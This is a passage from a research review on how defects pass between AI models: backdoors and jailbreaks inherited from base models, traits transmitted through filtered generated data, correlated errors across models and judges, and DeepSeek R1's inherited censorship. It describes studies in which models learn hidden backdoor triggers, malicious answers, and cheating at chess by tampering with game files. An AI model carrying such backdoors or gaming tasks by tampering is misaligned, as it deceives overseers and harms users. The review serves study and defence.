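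Planting a backdoor also cannot show how many released models already contain one. The researchers could measure whether the backdoor survived because they knew its trigger, but a developer with a downloaded model would not know the trigger and would have to depend on scanners that look for signs of a backdoor.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Some specially constructed inputs, known as jailbreaks, can make a safety-trained chat model comply with harmful requests, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Tan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models inherit this weakness from the model they started from.

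Researchers collected inputs that defeated the safeguards of several released models (jailbreaks) and tried them on five fine-tuned descendants of each model. The jailbreaks consistently worked better on descendants of the model they had defeated than on models fine-tuned from a different base. This comparison is needed because some jailbreaks work on many unrelated models.

Tan and colleagues also found that the base model's internal features could help predict which inputs would work on its descendants. This suggests that the weakness was already in the base model and that much of it remained after fine-tuning.

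A company may therefore gain less than it expects by keeping its fine-tuned model secret. An attacker can experiment on the public base without sending the company a suspicious request, and may have an input that works against the product on the day it is released. The attacker must first know or guess which base the company used. Attackers can find this in public records of model lineage, which also help owners trace inherited flaws.

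## Experiments on defects passed on through generated training data

The backdoors and jailbreaks in these experiments worked on other models because those models had inherited weights from the same base. A defect can also spread without copied weights, when one model trains on text that another generated.

In ordinary distillation, the defect is visible in the text the teacher model generates. If the teacher wrongly says that a drug is safe during pregnancy, a student built on any base model can learn the mistake. Some released models came to share their teacher's restrictions in the same way. But a careful enough reader could find the bad answers and delete them before training.

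*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that student models acquired a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to it. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026 under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student are copies of the same chat model. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before each request) saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on the rest, without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal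 Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number lists for each student and collecting 100 answers to each of 50 questions.

Cloud and colleagues' best-known result comes from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect, so training on numbers alone did not cause the change. In another control, they shuffled the numbers across all the answers. The student still saw every number but acquired much less of the preference. This suggests that most of the signal was in the order of the numbers, and that few numbers carried it individually.

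Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a harmful trait. Their teacher had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to roughly one open-ended question in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the control students. One answer, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, became the title of a news report by Hughes. Students also acquired the trait from the teacher's step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems.

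The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative version of this test in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a text, then had it answer 11,000 requests unrelated to counting or spelling. In their best set-up, a student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting after training on the teacher's answers. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. It reached 80.9% after training on letter counting directly, so it could learn the skill from examples, as in ordinary distillation, but not from the unrelated answers.

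### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount $D$. For a given set of inputs, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's initial outputs by about $JD$.

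The student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + D)\|^2$. A small step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J D.$$

The product of this step with $D$ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

$$D \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, D^{\top} J^{\top} J D = \eta\, \|JD\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. It stays where it is only if $JD = 0$, meaning the change in the teacher's weights does not affect the teacher's outputs on those inputs.

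Moving towards the teacher overall doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. For example, in a model with two weights where $D = (2, 1)$ and $J = (1, -1)$, $JD = 1$ and the student moves in the direction $(1, -1)$. Its first weight moves towards the teacher's, but its second moves away. If the second weight controlled the preference for owls, the student's preference for them would weaken.

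The theorem deals with this by assuming that the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step. If $L$ is the loss that this step reduced, then $D = -\varepsilon \nabla L$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and the student's step changes $L$ by about

$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, D \cdot \Delta \le 0.$$

So imitating the teacher on any inputs also reduces the loss that gave the teacher its trait, or at worst leaves it the same.

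If the student starts from different weights, it has its own matrix $J'$, and its step is $\eta J'^{\top} r$. Here $r$ contains every difference between the two models' outputs, most of which have nothing to do with the trait. The product of this step with $D$ can be positive or negative, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between different bases, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Where the assumptions fail

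In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights had not changed and it differed from the student only in its system prompt, so $D$ was zero and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest how its reasoning could extend to this case. They found that the system prompt has much the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding such a vector is like changing a layer's bias terms, so the prompted teacher behaves roughly as if its weights had changed. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait.

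They also give a more intuitive reason why the base matters. A vector for liking owls makes a model talk about owls, and it also makes the model slightly more likely to produce certain numbers, for reasons peculiar to that model. The filter removes mentions of owls but leaves the numbers. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce those number patterns by learning the same vector, which makes it talk about owls too. In a student with a different structure, the same numbers may have no connection with owls.

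A single vector does not fully explain the results, however. For letter counting, the best one that Dubiński and colleagues found reached 48.8%, well below the student's 59.8%.

The theorem also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, which for a language model are probabilities for every possible next token. A list of numbers contains only the tokens the teacher sampled, and a filter changes the selection further. This makes the signal noisy, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of generated examples.

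Transfer also depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it varied with the rank of the low-rank correction they trained. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, and both effects disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, or when they replaced Adam, the more usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, with plain gradient descent. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together. They used a much smaller model, and plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. It therefore seems too strong to call the phenomenon an artefact of low-rank training, although it is clearly sensitive to the training settings.

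Even the system prompt can affect how often the trait appears. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named a wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Replication results also differ on which models are susceptible. Nief and colleagues found transfer in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, whereas Blank and colleagues found it in a Llama 3.1 model as well.

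### Students with a different base

Tang and colleagues used families of small language models that differ in one respect at a time, such as the random starting weights for pretraining or the order of the training data. They had to retrain two of the models because the released versions were supposed to have different starting weights but did not. Each teacher model had a preference for a particular animal and generated lists of numbers. The researchers compared each student model trained on these lists with a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

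The table shows the percentage of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students. By chance, the first figure would rarely be above 5%.

| How the student's base differs from the teacher's | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
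| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of the data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160 or 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but in the Pythia family (the first four rows) it was far weaker without one. The difference was smaller in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points with the same base and 2.5 with different starting weights and training text. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after unusually long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

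In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Students could learn from the teacher's responses to meaningless noise even when their hidden layers started from different random weights or had a different architecture. Learning depended on compatible output heads, the final layers that turn a network's internal features into answers.

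Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, a method that developers increasingly use in post-training. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model did not consistently increase the transfer.

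The teacher's probabilities help explain this result. The text never mentioned bears, but the probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply, and between two models of different sizes it almost disappeared in one direction. Inspecting the probabilities could therefore have revealed much of the defect, even though reading the text could not.

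Visible and hidden transmission can be hard to tell apart in ordinary prose as well. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text, even though filters had removed the obvious references. Prose can carry hints of an opinion that a filter misses but any model could learn from. A reasonable first test is to train students built on several base models on the same data. If they all acquire the defect about equally, it probably comes from the content.

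### Backdoors and cheating

A love of owls is harmless, and a single instruction can induce it. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits could be passed on in the same way. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then used number lists it generated to train students with the same base model. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. The lists contained no women's names or French, so searching them for either would not have exposed the trait.

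In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on numbers from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers. These rates are fairly rough, since each student played only 64 games.

In the chess and main backdoor experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens. When a student trained only on the numbers themselves, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training.

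If it does happen there, developers who build on a popular base have more reason to worry than others, because they are more likely to train on text from another model built on the same base. They could not detect the risk from the text or from a record of copied weights.

### Defences

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's, although Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces the risk without removing it. Another is to train on only part of the teacher's text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the transfer to rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevented the transfer.

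According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), defences against traits passed on through generated data have so far required the developer to know which trait to look for. Even then, the developer may miss what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often acquires a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. If the teacher loves emerald, for example, a test for that preference could miss the student's new liking for a similar colour.

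Egan and colleagues' method doesn't need to know the trait. The developer has the suspect teacher generate data for several different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base on each dataset. The teacher's trait should affect every copy in much the same way, whereas the skills they learn should vary with the task. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary across the copies, the estimated direction of the trait is

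$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\|S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\|}.$$

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait changes the weights by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill changes them by 5, with a standard deviation of 3. The trait scores $1/0.01 = 100$ and the skill scores $5/9 \approx 0.6$, so the estimate lies almost entirely in the trait's direction, even though the skill changed the weights more.

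Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, seven of them new, including lists of names and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weights of the student trained on the tenth. This removed the animal preferences with little or no loss of performance on the task. Moving the weights far in the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could show a developer what the hidden trait is.

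The formula always produces some direction, so a person still has to check whether it corresponds to a trait. The tests covered one model and used low-rank training. The traits tested were animal preferences that the teacher had for every task. Egan and colleagues leave the study of backdoors to future work. A backdoor may be harder to find this way because the teacher shows it only in some contexts.

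## Measurements of whether different models fail on the same cases

If a voice assistant cannot understand someone's speech, that person will probably try another company's assistant. Whether that helps depends on how often the two products fail on the same speech. Researchers have measured this kind of overlap by giving the same inputs to many finished models and comparing their mistakes.

### Commercial prediction services

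*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit that sent the same inputs to commercial services each year from 2020 to 2022. The services recognised spoken commands, judged whether a review was favourable, or named the emotion on a face. The audit covered three services for each task, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) puts the total at 1.7 million data points.

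In each of the eleven datasets, all three services failed on the same input more often than expected by chance. The rate of joint failure ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%. The table shows five of the datasets. The expected rate assumes independent errors, and the last column is the outcome homogenisation ratio.

| Inputs | Error rate of the best service | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
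|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (EXPW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Food-delivery reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The ratio of 260 is so high because the services rarely fail. If one recording in a hundred were inaudible, all three would fail on it and the ratio would be about 260, even if the services had nothing in common. The share of the best service's errors that the other two also make is more useful to a customer. In many of the datasets it is about half, so when the best service fails someone, there is a roughly even chance that neither of the others will work.

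When a single service improved, the improvement was smallest on inputs that all three had failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Inputs that the other two services also failed made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's service, for example, made 303 fewer errors on the food-delivery reviews in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but began to fail 78 others that the other two also failed, so the number of reviews that all three failed did not fall.

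### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a finer comparison, because two models that fail the same question may choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published results from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

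When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. If each had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% of the time. On HELM the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random picking.

Kim and colleagues then regressed each pair's agreement on what the two models had in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared company added 6.6. But two average models with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong, so most of the agreement beyond what random picking would produce doesn't depend on either factor. Two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights, so the 7.6 points don't measure the effect of a shared base model.

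More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points on HELM.

A few pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, probably because one is a version of the other that can also process images. For a Google model and one from a company called Writer, the figure was 99.87%, with different answers to only about four of roughly 3,100 such questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between these two models. Independently trained models seem unlikely to agree this closely, so either the two have more in common than their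 developers have disclosed or the leaderboard's data contains a mistake.

### Models that mark other models

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company or architecture as the judge and counted an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own.

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of them questions the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 20% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts another 12% of the weaker model's answers and scores it at 72%. A model closely related to the judge, also right on the same 60% but agreeing with the judge on 97% of the joint errors, would score 79%. A model more accurate than the judge tends to lose marks, because the judge rejects every correct answer to a question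 the judge itself got wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who relies on such a judge may therefore miss the defects that the judge shares with the tested model.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real CVs for 30 real job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$) if each firm had ranked the applicants at random. The share with no interview was somewhat higher than 20% when all the firms used models from one company, or the latest model from each company. It was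 75% when they all used the same model, because they all interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

The 0.3% is a poor standard of comparison because it assumes that firms choose applicants at random. If 20 firms used 20 unrelated models that all identified the best quarter of applicants perfectly, 75% would get no interview even though no model had made a mistake. The firms in each simulated market were filling the same job, so some of the overlap probably reflects real differences between applicants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their exclusion rate ignores how well the applicants fit the job.

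Their second simulation limited the number of jobs, with 60 applicants competing for one job at each of 30 firms. Its results agreed with Peng and Garg's theory of monoculture. Successful applicants came closest to their first choices when all the firms used the same model. In that market, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

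Kim and colleagues measured how the firms fared using a smaller set of applicants whom people had also rated. Among the markets that used language models, the firms did worst when they all used the same one. They did best with the latest models, which shared more errors than randomly chosen models but were more accurate. In this market, at least, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

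### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

None of these results shows why the errors coincide. The simplest explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose three unrelated services each fail on 10% of inputs, but a quarter of the inputs are hard and have a failure rate of 35%, while the rest have a rate of 1.7%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, all three services fail on about

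$$0.25 \times 0.35^3 + 0.75 \times 0.017^3 \approx 1.07\%$$

of inputs. That is almost eleven times the 0.1% that the overall error rates would suggest.

Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. To reproduce the joint failures, they typically had to assume that 20% to 30% of inputs were two to five times as hard as average. They call these values quite extreme, but a minority of noisy recordings or ambiguous reviews could plausibly cause most of the errors. Difficulty could also explain why improvements rarely helped with joint failures, since the hardest errors are usually the last to be fixed.

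Ten people had labelled each photograph in one set of faces, and joint failures were more common on the photographs they disagreed about. But all three services also failed on some photographs that nearly everyone found easy.

A second check used 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two models and two dermatologists had classified as malignant or benign. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, which a shared base model could not explain. On the 356 photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models' errors overlapped no more than expected by chance. The cases where both models failed were concentrated among the 155 photographs that both dermatologists got wrong. But both models were also right about those photographs more often than expected, and Toups and colleagues could not explain this.

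Difficulty doesn't fully explain the shared failures. For the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, while for the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind, which suggests that the models shared a weakness the dermatologists didn't have. Both models could have been trained on too few photographs of dark skin, in which case the cause would be similar data and not necessarily a shared base.

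Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same error. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, and two strong models give the true answer to all of these. Both models are really wrong on another 5%, and they give the same wrong answer to a third of those. Their measured agreement is then (5 + 1.7)/10 = 67%. Two weaker models might also give the true answer to every mislabelled question but both be really wrong on 45% of questions. If they also agree on a third of those, their measured agreement is (5 + 15)/50 = 40%. More accurate models would then seem to share more errors, which is what Kim and colleagues found. They mention a related possibility, that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so more accurate models tend to choose them.

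In at least one case, mislabelled answers were not the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on about fifteen small models that answered estimation questions such as Fermi problems, which require reasoning to a rough figure. Different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other models, which counts against a shared base as the main cause.

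### The choice of baseline

Any claim that models agree too much needs a standard for how much they should agree. Toups and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, all compare the observed agreement with that of models whose answers are independent in some specified sense. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on that specification. (One of them, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.)

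They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its basic form, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these numbers to every answer option separately, so that the formula could also allow for tempting wrong answers. They then measured how strongly the remaining errors of each pair of models were correlated.

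The models' errors were strongly correlated without the term $d_i$, as earlier studies had found. Adding the term removed much of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models on HELM. The HELM models may therefore fail together only because some questions are hard.

But the same method can also hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 simple models that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests had all learned from the same data in much the same way, so their errors should be similar. But when they were analysed alone, Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation. The correlation appeared only when they added models of other types. If every forest misjudges a person, that person looks like a hard case until another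 kind of model gets them right. OpenAI's models on HELM likewise seemed independent of each other when analysed alone, but not when the analysis included other companies' models.

The HELM result could mean either that the models are independent once difficulty is accounted for, or that they are all so alike that their similarity can't be detected in the data. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which is right. Adding more terms to the formula doesn't help, because they prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, for instance by treating every possible combination of right and wrong answers as its own type of question.

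The results for Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, were clearer. When Jo and colleagues described each model by two abilities instead of one, the models fell into two groups. These groups matched the models' origins fairly well, including their contributor and family, and neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained them. This is better evidence that lineage matters than the raw rates of agreement, although models with the same origin often share training data and methods as well as weights.

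Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose a different baseline. They gave 38 models the questions of ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. The expected rate was

$$\frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i\,p_j} \times \bar{h},$$

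where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates and $\bar{h}$ is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide on a given question. A wrong answer that tempts everyone therefore raises the expected rate too. Some excess agreement remained, mostly between 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

This baseline still doesn't fully allow for difficulty, because the fraction is calculated as if the two models' errors fell on unrelated questions. If both models fail on exactly the hard half of a test, where any two wrong answers coincide 40% of the time, the observed rate is 0.40, the expected rate is 0.13, and the calculated excess is 0.31. Hard questions alone could therefore produce a larger excess than Tieman and Markou found.

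Their comparison of different pairs is more informative, since all the models faced the same questions. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program gained by compressing two models' answers together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, the distance between two texts is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

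After the part that character frequencies alone could explain was removed, the most distant pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement as the closest ones (0.086 versus 0.167). The association held on all ten benchmarks after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Models that write alike in this technical sense therefore tend to fail on the same cases. But the similarity could come from shared weights, similar post-training or the settings used to generate the text.

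Similarity of meaning did not predict joint failure in the same way. The average excess was 0.141 for pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. This limits what one can infer about joint failure from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also object that the baseline for that result was answers to unrelated prompts. Two texts about time will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a text about cooking. Schaeffer and colleagues find that some similarity remains, and leave open whether the hivemind is real.

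People can also serve as the baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences models and readers picked out as important in a text, and found that the models agreed with each other several times more than they agreed with the readers. Using a human baseline avoids guessing how hard the task is, but the result depends on which people are chosen. The two dermatologists, for example, had more errors in common than the two models did.

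### Agreement that the test itself creates

Some shared errors come from how researchers run or score a test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within one model, such groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, this pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended mostly on one small model. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in every rotation, a marginal excess of grouping remained, which Ali linked to that small model and to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

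*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. It defines a model's error as the probability it gave minus the outcome (1 or 0), and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible reasons.

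However, both errors contain the same outcome, and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86,$$

even though neither knows anything and their forecasts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore not in itself evidence that the models have a flaw in common. The CV ratings have a milder version of this problem, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any mistake in it appears in both errors.

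### Separating a shared base from shared data

Models with the same base also share its pretraining data, so a comparison of related with unrelated models cannot distinguish the effect of the weights from that of the data. That requires another kind of pair, in which two bases learned from the same data but started from different random weights. Let $A$ be the average agreement of each kind of pair on the same test. Then

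$$\text{effect of shared weights} = A_{\text{same base}} - A_{\text{same data, different bases}},$$

$$\text{effect of shared data} = A_{\text{same data, different bases}} - A_{\text{different data}}.$$

If these three rates were 55%, 48% and 42%, for instance, shared weights would account for 7 points and shared pretraining data for 6. The remaining 42% would include chance, hard questions, mistakes in the answer key and anything else common to all the models. These affect every kind of pair in much the same way, so they largely cancel in the subtraction, and the method doesn't require an estimate of how often independent models should agree. It works only if the models are about equally accurate, because accuracy affects agreement.

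Researchers would need separate task data for each model. They would also need several bases of each kind, because one unusual base affects every pair it belongs to. Tieman and Markou allow for this by treating their 703 pairs as evidence about 38 models, not as 703 separate observations. Repeating the comparison with frozen features and with full fine-tuning would show how far adaptation reduces the effect of shared weights.

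The hardest part of the test is finding base models trained on truly different data, because most developers draw on the same web. Outsiders can't run the test on commercial services without the companies' help. Toups and colleagues could not tell whether shared components caused the joint failures they had measured, because they could not find out what data or models the services used. The test is feasible now for small open models, since Tang and colleagues have used pairs that differ only in their starting weights. Testing a leading model would require someone to pay for a second full pretraining run.

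## Documented cases of inherited failures

Real incidents seldom come with the control models needed to test for inheritance. Investigators start with a fault in a product and work backwards to find its source. Inheritance is *demonstrated* if a comparison rules out the other likely sources, for instance by showing that a model lacked the fault until a developer trained it on another model's answers. It is *probable* if there is good evidence of the fault and of a route by which it could have been inherited, but no such comparison. Sometimes there is no inheritance, and *one service fails for all its users* because they all send their requests to the same model.

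### DeepSeek's refusals

R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When a question touches on Chinese politics, it often skips the reasoning and gives a stock response, usually a statement of the government's position and occasionally a refusal.

Whether this is a defect depends on who is judging it. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) explains that China requires public AI services to uphold "socialist core values". Under a February 2024 standard, developers must test each model on at least 300 questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. For a company elsewhere that wants a tool to answer questions about history, the same behaviour is a fault.

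*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes two sources of the restrictions on DeepSeek R1's answers. Filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app, and post-training builds further restrictions into the model's weights. Downloaded copies of R1 run without the server filters but retain the restrictions in the weights.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 topics.

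DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. The Llama versions are better evidence of whether refusals came from R1, because Qwen has political restrictions of its own. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. Using it, they found that Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, answered requests about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while the version distilled from R1 refused them. Naseh and colleagues also recorded a distilled model giving R1's stock refusal word for word.

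This is demonstrated inheritance, because the base model lacked the restriction before DeepSeek trained it on R1's output. It is less clear how much of the restriction carried over. The larger Llama version gave censored answers to only about 15 of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected (0.15%), and no distilled model exceeded 0.30%. The difference in method probably explains part of the gap, since a program that searches for refusals can find them even if they are rare, whereas Naseh and colleagues mostly used posts from Reddit and Twitter. But both tests covered the most sensitive historical events, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

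### A repair that came undone

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to train the restrictions out of R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, it identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's page for the resulting model, describes a test on over a thousand examples with human and automated judges. Naseh and colleagues ran their own 10,030 prompts on the model through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers.

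Perplexity's model did not always answer correctly, though. When Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer the same questions, an OpenAI model acting as judge rated R1's answers more accurate 58% of the time. In one answer, Perplexity's model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

Rager and colleagues tested a smaller model from Perplexity, which it had made by retraining the distilled Llama version. In its original 16-bit form, the model discussed Tiananmen Square freely. In a quantised copy with 8-bit weights, it refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, and its reply about Tiananmen Square began with R1's stock refusal. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit form during development but was serving the 8-bit copy to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.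 (The clean result that Naseh and colleagues obtained is compatible with this if they used the larger model or ran their prompts after the fix.)

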